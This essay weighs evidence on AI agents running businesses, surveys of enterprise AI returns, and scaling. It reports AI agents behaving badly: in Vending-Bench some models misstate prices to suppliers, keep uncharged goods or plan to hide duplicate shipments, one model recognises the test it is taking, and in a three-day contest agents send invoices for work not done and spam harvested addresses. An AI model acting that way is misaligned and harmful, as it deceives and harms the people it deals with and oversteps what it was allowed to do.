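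Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" overnight. In another message, Cash told Claudius that sales stood at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. A third agent, which designed custom merchandise, did better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate.

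Staff could still manipulate the shop. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the manager "Big Dawg". The name became "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had suggested it, and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive.

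Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters persuaded the machine to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

It's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic changed the models, instructions, tools and roles in overlapping steps, and IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the effect of any one change therefore can't be isolated. Anthropic also reported that customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have raised margins even if Claudius hadn't improved. A clean comparison would have tested Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones.

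Some evidence suggests that procedures mattered a lot. Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, as would be expected once it stopped guessing. Some of the profit on tungsten cubes had little to do with AI, because Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine and no longer had to pay for outside engraving.

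The agent's eagerness to please was harder to fix. Better prompts reduced the unwise discounts, but staff still found other ways to exploit it after two model upgrades and the addition of a full set of business software. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that the trait comes from training. It also supports the skeptics' complaint about reliability, because a shop has to deal with dishonest customers too.

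### A simulated year with a vending machine

Project Vend grew out of a simulation in which Andon Labs can change the model and keep everything else the same. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version in February 2025. Each task was simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed badly in some runs. Typically the agent acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, then got stuck in a loop or gave up. The Decoder reports that this happened whatever the size of the context window, so filling the context window doesn't explain it.

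The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harsher. It gives the agent $500 and one simulated year, and the score is the bank balance at the end. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and its run would end soon afterwards. Andon Labs also added better tools for notes and reminders and changed the scoring, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

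The balances below are averages of five or six runs. They come from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column gives the spread where the leaderboard lists it.

| Model | Average final balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | ± $1,346 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
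| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |

Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its starting money, while Grok 4.7 made about $10,000 in the same simulation. This is evidence, which Project Vend couldn't provide, that a better model can make a failing business profitable without new procedures. But newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 also did worse than earlier versions. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differed by only $245, far less than the spread of either model's results, so the difference doesn't establish which is better.

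The best models also fail in a different way from those of early 2025. Andon Labs finds that they use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. They differ from the other models in getting good prices from suppliers, and some do this dishonestly. Opus 5.5 understated its previous distributor's prices to a new supplier, quoting about 79 percent of what it had paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real company that did this could face lawsuits, so these scores may overstate what the models would earn in practice. But dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra has the highest and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

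Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's balance. All the scores are low by that standard, though an ordinary person might earn far less than $63,000. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000.

Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November 2026. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognized the vending-machine simulation and recalled from the paper that each product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and ordered in small quantities, which lost it the wholesale discount. Contamination usually inflates scores, but it may have lowered this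 one. Fable 5.1 had also done poorly, so the model's suspicion that it was being tested may not be the whole explanation.

### Shops with leases and employees

By August 2025, seven real machines were in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to full-sized businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages, while people do the physical work.

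The best-known example is Andon Market, a San Francisco store managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna found contractors, interviewed applicants and wrote an employee handbook that impressed the founders, but they were less impressed by its memory. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and that its scheduling mistakes closed the store for three days. In August it fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that someone first had to remind Luna of the attendance rules it had written.

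Luna started with $100,000. By September it had $60,000 left, and SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, reported that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. At that rate the remaining money would last another seven or eight months, while the lease was for three years.

The store is a poor experiment, however. SFGate's reporter had to use a telephone to order a soda from Luna because the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it, an arrangement better suited to a demonstration than a business, and Luna heard "Olipop" as "lollipop". The clerk told Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) that the staff weren't pushing sales. Accounts also differ on how independent Luna is. Andon Labs' premise is that no human makes the decisions, but SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to approve them, and the clerk said he felt almost as if he were running the store alongside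 an AI with a checklist.

Assessments of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm depended heavily on their timing. The agent running the café, Mona, uses Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. On May 12, Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that the café had taken in $5,700 since mid-April and spent over $16,000, under a headline describing it as heading inexorably out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS (2026) published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

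A few weeks of trading don't support either headline. A new café buys equipment and supplies before it has regular customers, and Andon Labs hoped the early losses were mostly setup costs. Some purchases were clearly bad, including 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought Mona forgot earlier orders once they fell outside its context window. If so, the same kind of failure that the first Vending-Bench found occurred in a real business more than a year later.

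### Three days to make money

Two contests from late 2026 each gave agents only about three days. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Meta's Muse was idle for more than 40 hours straight.

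The total loss was nearly $3,200, but about $2,800 of that paid for running the models. The agents spent only around $360 of their combined $2,100 on transactions. The invoices and the spam are more worrying than the losses, and they are good evidence that some current models can't safely work unsupervised with such an open-ended instruction.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December, used newer models and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the agents could advertise but not contact strangers directly, and had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money, a total of $2,742 before counting the cost of the AI.

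| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. It read the delivery rule too literally and turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who could have been available in time. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three. Such a short contest penalizes the advertising that a new business needs, and a ranking by profit is a poor guide to which agent would have had a working business a month later.

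Fable made eleven sales, mostly of printed funeral programs and energy-code reports for builders. Across its five businesses, it brought in $698 and spent about $1,711, for a loss of $1,013. Faisal reports that 1.7 percent of its advertising clicks led to sales, compared with around 4 percent for a typical business run by people. Eleven sales at 1.7 percent implies roughly 650 clicks. At 4 percent, those clicks would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640 in revenue. Fable would then have nearly broken even, ignoring the cost of filling the extra orders.

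That estimate is rough because it rests on only 11 sales. If customers arrive independently, 11 sales in one run are compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 20. The businesses also launched on November 30, when holiday shopping distorts demand. The contest is therefore weak evidence about how far these models are from making a profit. It does show that they hadn't made one yet under these conditions, so it doesn't contradict skeptics who say that agents can't reliably build a business from nothing.

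### Paid freelance work

Many of the problems in these businesses arose in choosing a product, setting a price and finding a buyer, before any work for a customer began. The Remote Labor Index avoids those problems by giving agents real paid freelance projects. It counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. At the time, this strongly supported Marcus's view of agents, and unlike a shop's losses, it couldn't be blamed on a bad location or a slow month.

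In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 met a professional's standard on 41.3 percent of projects, compared with about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Three weeks after that report, Fable 5.2 lost an average of $203 per business, so agents have become much better at jobs a client has already defined than at running a company. Even on defined jobs, most of Fable 5.2's work still fell below a professional's standard.

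## Surveys reporting little business return from generative AI

An AI agent can do a well-defined job to a professional standard and still earn its buyer nothing, because the company also has to find suitable jobs for it, check its work and make use of the time it saves. Surveys of business returns measure the combined result, and the number skeptics quote most comes from one of them. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported that 95 percent of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), despite $30 billion to $40 billion of investment. They wrote for Project NANDA, a group with roots at MIT that designs protocols for AI agents.

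Most people learned of the claim from Fortune, where Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report* on August 18 that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies tied to AI fell that week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, also mentions another possible cause, a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bubble in AI startups.

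### Where the 95 percent came from

Between January and June 2025, the NANDA team interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Estrada's article gives larger numbers, 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, which Kahn repeated. Nothing in the report shows that 95 percent of organizations got zero return. The closest evidence is a chart of how far organizations got with custom tools, built or bought for a particular task, and with general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT.

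| Share of organizations that | Custom tools | General-purpose tools |
|---|---|---|
| investigated them | 60% | 80% |
| piloted them | 20% | 50% |
| successfully implemented them | 5% | 40% |
| succeeded, among those that piloted them | 25% | 80% |

The last row comes from dividing 5 by 20, which gives a quarter, and 40 by 50, which gives four fifths. The 95 percent without a successful custom tool is made up of 15 percent that had piloted one without success so far, 40 percent that had looked into one but not piloted it, and 40 percent that had never looked. Rob Wiblin, of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares counting all 95 percent as failures to saying that 95 percent of Tinder users have failing marriages when 80 percent have never been on a date.

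So among organizations that tried a custom tool, a quarter succeeded, five times the rate in the headlines. The rate per pilot could be lower, because a company that ran four pilots and kept one would probably count as a success. In one paragraph of their summary, Challapally and colleagues mix the two measures, applying the 95 percent to organizations and the 5 percent to pilots.

The corrected figure is also very uncertain. If the chart is based on the 52 interviews, 5 percent is two or three organizations and 20 percent is about ten. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 1 to 16 percent for three successes among 52, and roughly 7 to 65 percent for three among ten. Challapally and colleagues warn that sample sizes vary between categories, but they don't report the sizes.

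Another of the report's statistics is hard to reconcile with either rate. It states that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time and tools built in-house about 33 percent. If those are success rates, the overall rate must lie between them, well above a quarter. A looser definition of success might explain the difference. Or the two numbers could be shares of all deployments, which is how the report's table labels them and would explain why they add up to almost exactly 100.

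### No return and no measured return

The chart counts a custom tool as successful only if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The methods appendix defines success as deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable indicators, and says the team measured returns six months after the pilot. The executive summary describes the same 5 percent only as tools that reached production. A tool that saves its users a little time every week would not meet the chart's definition but might meet the other two.

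None of these definitions equates failure with zero return. Kevin Werbach, a Wharton business school professor, pointed this out in a post that *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes at length. Werbach could not find where the 95 percent figure came from and called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

A return from generative AI can go unmeasured. Suppose a company has 1,000 office workers who each cost $80,000 a year, and it gives them all a chatbot for $20 a month each. If the chatbot saves them 3 percent of their time, the average saving for Danish users in Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models* (2025), that time is worth $2.4 million a year, and the subscriptions cost $240,000. But the accounts show only the $240,000 unless the company sells more, hires fewer people or cancels a contract. If the workers do nothing useful with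 the saved time, the accounts are accurate and the company has lost money.

A procurement executive asked the NANDA team how to put a value on a tool that only helps a team work faster. The clearest savings in the report come from expenses that companies eliminated. Some saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts.

Some of the critics also overstated their case. Wiblin says a quarter of custom projects rapidly turned a profit, but the chart's definition also counts productivity gains without profit. Raynovich cites more than 130 published case studies in which companies reported benefits, though he admits the collection is biased toward success. He also interprets the energy industry's score of zero to mean that the NANDA team found no gains there, but the score measures how much AI has disrupted the industry's structure.

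Definitions matter at least as much in other surveys. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) cites, alongside the 95 percent figure, an October 2025 Wharton report that found about 75 percent of enterprises already had a positive return. *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) reported that 3 percent of organizations had met their productivity and savings goals. These results can all be true. For example, a company that hoped to cut costs by 20 percent and cut them by 5 has a positive return but has missed its goal, and it might or might not call the effect "marked".

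### The authors' explanation and their interest in it

Challapally and colleagues blamed the low returns on a "learning gap". They said most business AI tools don't remember corrections, adapt to a company's way of working or improve with use. Employees therefore liked ChatGPT for quick jobs but preferred a person, by nine to one, for long or complex ones.

The report proposed agents with lasting memory, connected by protocols that include NANDA's own. According to Wiblin, all four authors were working on agent systems, and the report didn't disclose this as a conflict of interest, though an attentive reader could have inferred it from the acknowledgments, which describe what NANDA builds. Kahn also raised the possible incentive, but saw no sign that the team had skewed its results. An interest in selling agents is a reason to want better evidence for the diagnosis, though it doesn't make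 the diagnosis wrong. The report's evidence is mostly what buyers said they disliked.

The report's own ranking of obstacles only partly fits the diagnosis. Unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first and concerns about the model's output quality ranked second, though the report lists model quality among the "myths" about what holds AI back.

Challapally gave his public explanation in Estrada's original article, before most of the criticism, saying that general tools stall in companies because they don't learn from or adapt to the work. MIT later described the report as unpublished work without peer review. Kahn partly defended it by arguing that earlier surveys had found similar results. Capgemini reported in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global reported in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42 percent of generative AI pilots. Those surveys support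 the view that many pilots fail, but neither comes close to showing that 95 percent of organizations get nothing.

Kahn also concluded that the problem was how companies used the technology, not the technology itself. The report is more critical of the technology than Kahn is, because a tool that can't learn from corrections has a technical limitation. The game-playing models in ARC-AGI-3 had a similar one, since they kept nothing from one game to the next. Skeptics could have built a stronger argument on this limitation than on the 95 percent figure.

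### Better evidence from executives and payrolls

Three papers from 2026 can be cited, without the NANDA report, to argue that measured returns have been low. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American finance chiefs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records of their pay and hours.

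| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | nearly 6,000 executives | AI's effect on sales per employee over three years, as executives judged it | 89% saw none; average gain 0.29% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 734 finance executives | AI's effect on revenue per employee in 2025, from executives' answers | gain of about 0.6% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces | recorded pay and hours up to December 2024 | no average effect larger than 2% |

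The four-country survey, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, is much stronger evidence than 52 interviews. It ran mostly through central banks that had checked who their respondents were, and in earlier rounds the executives' forecasts of their own sales and hiring had matched what happened later quite closely.

However, its 89 percent figure is a share of all firms, including those that didn't use AI. Only 69 percent of the firms used any AI, a category that includes robots and older kinds of machine learning, and 41 percent used language models to generate text. If every firm that reported an effect used AI, then 11 out of 69, or about 16 percent of users, noticed a change in productivity, which is still a small minority.

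The executives also used AI little themselves, averaging 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent didn't use it at all. The survey's answer choices were broad ranges, so an executive whose firm had gained half a percent in sales per employee from AI would probably have reported no effect. If every firm that reported no effect had actually gained half a percent, the average gain would be about 0.7 percent instead of 0.29. Either figure, spread over three years, would be very hard to see in national productivity statistics.

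Baslandze and colleagues found higher gains in finance and high-skill services, above 2 percent. When asked directly, executives put the rise in output per worker in 2025 at around 2 percent, but their answers about revenue and employment implied only about 0.6 percent. The researchers think that revenue lags behind real improvements and misses some gains in quality. The executives may instead have been mistaken, as programmers in METR's study were when they thought AI had saved them time, and the survey data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

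The gains are small, but companies also spend little on AI. The median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on it in 2026, and the median large firm $258, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. For a worker who costs $60,000 a year, $357 is 0.6 percent. A gain of that size would cover the spending, but few chief executives would notice it.

Surveys disagree on how many firms use AI. Yotzov and colleagues cite the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, in which adoption rose from 5 percent in February 2024 to 18 percent in December 2025. Their own figure for American firms at about the same time was 78 percent, and McKinsey's for organizations in 2025 was 88 percent. The surveys differ in their wording, the firms they reach and what they count as AI. A study that counts a firm as an adopter because one person drafts emails with a chatbot will almost automatically find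 a low average return.

### What happened to pay and hours in Denmark

The Danish study doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what AI achieved. It covers 11 occupations in which chatbots should matter early, among them software developers, accountants, journalists and customer support staff. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, using a method called difference-in-differences:

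effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the adopters' average pay before and after chatbots arrived, and N₁ and N₂ are the same averages for non-adopters. If adopters' pay rose by 8 percent and non-adopters' by 7.5 percent, the estimated effect would be half a percentage point. The method removes any constant difference between the groups, such as adopters always having been better paid. It assumes that without chatbots both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate.

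The estimated effects on both pay and hours centered on zero. They were also near zero for people who used chatbots every day, for those who said they were much more productive, and for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, paid for their own versions and trained their staff. At those workplaces, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay, but that doesn't rule out an effect on productivity. If workers had received all of a 3 percent time saving as higher pay, the study would have detected the increase. If they had received half, pay would have risen by 1.5 percent, which the data can't exclude. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so their recorded hours would not be expected to fall. The researchers had company financial records only up to 2022 and couldn't measure output.

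The study is strong evidence against forecasts of immediate upheaval in the labor market, because the Danish labor market is flexible and chatbots were already widely used there. It also casts doubt on the popular idea that AI explains weak hiring of young people. Early-career employment declined in occupations exposed to AI, but no more at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that hadn't. The records stop in December 2024, though, before most companies had used a reasoning model or an agent, so the study doesn't measure the effects of those tools on pay or hours.

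### Why returns can come late

Economists have seen a useful technology fail to show up in the statistics before. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity numbers. One explanation is the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips at first, because companies have to spend time on training and reorganization that produce nothing they can sell, and rises later.

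A hypothetical firm has 100 people who each produce one unit of output. In the first year, four of them instead choose AI tools, write rules for their use and train colleagues, while the other 96 become 2 percent more productive. Output is 96 × 1.02, or about 98 units, so measured productivity has fallen by 2 percent. Two years later, one person looks after the tools, and the other 99 are 5 percent more productive than at the start. Output is about 104 units, but a survey after the first year would have recorded a failure.

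Danish workplaces show signs of this kind of adjustment. At those that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, including checking the AI's output and writing policies for its use. Chen and Stratton found a similar obstacle at software firms, a bottleneck in code review. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 40 percent of respondents at large organizations said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year before. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. Almost a third of all respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI.

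The J-curve fits less well with what companies spend on AI. Earlier waves of computing required large investments in equipment, while the typical firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey rents its AI by subscription. If a company has bought some licenses and changed nothing else, its returns are low because its use of AI is shallow, not because it is at the bottom of a J-curve, and they will stay low until that use changes. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reported in November that most companies still hadn't worked out what to do after giving their staff access to AI.

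The lag argument can also fit any survey result, because low returns can always be taken to mean that the benefits are still on their way. Surveys can test the argument only if it includes a date by which the benefits should appear and an estimate of their size.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or roughly by the end of 2028. American executives expected about 2.3 percent. The researchers plan to repeat the survey twice a year. If the reported gain is still around 0.3 percent in late 2028, with far better models available throughout, a lag between adopting AI and seeing gains will be a poor explanation. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) already gives some reason to doubt the forecast, since it reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable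 link to productivity.

If the lag argument is right, the firms that started early and reorganized the most should gain first. The evidence for this is mixed. British information and communications firms reported an average gain of 0.8 percent, well above the figure for all firms. But the Danish workplaces that had invested most in chatbots showed no more change in employment or total pay than the others.

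### What customers' spending shows

Fortune reported in November 2026, from a securities filing, that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Growth that fast would be hard to explain if customers got nothing from AI, because they would presumably stop paying for it. Companies might pay for a disappointing pilot once, but sales on this scale would be difficult to sustain if most buyers gave up after trying the product.

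Revenue is still only indirect evidence of value. Buyers expect a benefit but may be wrong, and managers may also buy AI because competitors have it or investors ask about it. Total revenue combines spending by customers who renewed after a year of use with spending by those still experimenting. Renewal rates would be better evidence, and spending by companies that had measured their results would be better still.

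Skeptics sometimes reply that AI companies sell below cost, so customers may be buying something they wouldn't want at its real price. At least for Anthropic in 2026, the subsidy was too small to account for the demand. Its operating loss in the quarter was $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue, so a price rise of roughly 3 percent would have covered it if no customers had left. The company had made an operating profit the quarter before, and it mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

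The loss is better evidence for Marcus's argument about sellers. Anthropic multiplied its revenue by 12 and still made no operating profit that quarter, which fits his description of profits as elusive. The loss isn't evidence of whether customers got their money's worth.

### Which skeptical claim low returns support

The surveys support the claim that generative AI had produced little measurable benefit for the average company by the end of 2025, but not the claims that language models can't reason or that scaling has stopped working. A capable model can fail commercially for reasons unrelated to its ability. Finance chiefs who hadn't invested in AI cited untrained staff and privacy concerns as well as immature technology.

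Marcus reads low returns as confirmation of his warnings about reliability. One of the NANDA team's interviews, with a corporate lawyer, shows why that is only partly justified. Her firm had paid $50,000 for a contract analysis tool, but she drafted with ChatGPT because the tool's summaries were rigid, although the vendor said that both ran on the same technology. She also wouldn't use ChatGPT for sensitive contracts, because it didn't retain clients' preferences and kept repeating the same mistakes. Her complaint about ChatGPT is much closer to Marcus's warnings than her complaint about the tool, which concerns the product, and a survey of returns can't distinguish between these problems.

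## Model launches that fell short of expectations

Skeptics cited disappointing launches as evidence that scaling brings diminishing returns. In late 2024, there were reports that progress inside the AI companies was slowing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 then disappointed many users in early 2025, and GPT-5 disappointed far more that August. But a launch can also disappoint because the price is high, the product is faulty or the developer promised too much. A disappointing launch is evidence about scaling only if the model itself is weak and the developer had scaled something up.

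### What ten times the computing power buys

Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then refine it in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The error in the scaling law is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

L = −average of ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss, L, of 0.69. Its perplexity, e^L, would be 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

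The podcast CoRecursive reproduces the 2020 charts by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in which loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and parameters. Their exponent for computing power, the b in L = a · C^(−b), was about 0.05. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the loss by

10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

which is a cut of about 11 percent. A hundred times the computing power cuts the loss by 21 percent, and halving it would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much.

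The scaling law predicts that a company spending ten times as much will get an 11 percent lower loss. The dispute is over how much that reduction improves a model's abilities. Weights & Biases, in an account of how OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team thinks about pretraining, says that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in behavior. Marcus doubts this. The law has no term for ability, so it can't settle the dispute.

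### The slowdown of late 2024

The writer Cal Newport made the best-known version of the slowdown argument in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in The New Yorker in August 2025. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were breakthroughs because OpenAI had built larger models and trained them on more text. At some point after GPT-4, by his account, companies kept scaling up but gained less from it, and from around the autumn of 2024 they turned to post-training. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. He thought post-training could improve products step by step but not produce the large leaps that AI executives were promising.

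Outsiders could hardly check the first part of this account, because companies rarely published their models' loss. OpenAI released its loss figures in November 2026, and they support Newport. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly stronger than GPT-4's, though it came nearly three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models.

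The second part has held up less well. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and the best score on it has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes the irony that the faster trend began when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

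Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This exception fits Newport's view that the gains were narrow. Reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of setup, so models may have improved fastest where companies trained them most. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration was really in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later.

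### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4

GPT-4.5 came closest to a direct test of scaling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it that February as the company's largest and best chat model, and promised that every tenfold increase in computing power brings new capabilities. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. It did not write out a chain of working before answering. OpenAI's own tests compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

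| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, with a wide lead on factual knowledge. But o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and on one of the two coding tests, so customers who could buy either model had little reason to choose GPT-4.5 for that kind of work.

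GPT-4.5's gains were also hard to notice in use. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes Karpathy, who found everything a little better but in ways that were difficult to point to. He recalled having the same trouble finding clear examples where GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. In his informal poll, people preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-4.5's in four of five rounds, although testers in OpenAI's comparison had preferred GPT-4.5 about 57 to 63 percent of the time.

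GPT-4.5's main problem as a product was its price. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which was 30 and 15 times as much as for GPT-4o. The model was also slow: it took 112 seconds to draw a pelican on a bicycle for Willison. OpenAI said from the start that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers. The improvement over GPT-4o was poor value for most customers, a kind of diminishing return that the scaling law doesn't measure.

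Llama 4 is weaker evidence, because Meta's misleading marketing of it has no bearing on whether scaling works. In April 2025 Meta released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. It advertised a high ranking for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released placed far lower.

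Behemoth is more relevant to the question of whether scaling still works. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) observes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Behemoth used more than three times as much and still didn't clearly beat the best models from competing companies. Extra compute evidently doesn't guarantee a better model, but the result doesn't show whether the cause was a limit of scaling or mistakes in one company's training run.

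### What went wrong with GPT-5

Sam Altman introduced GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, by comparing using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". OpenAI's launch post made narrower claims, such as significant gains in following instructions and using tools over many steps, but people remembered Altman's comparison. Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He found that it still broke the rules of chess and mislabeled parts of objects in pictures. He wrote that it might be cheaper and moderately better on quantitative measures, but that it failed in the same ways as its predecessors.

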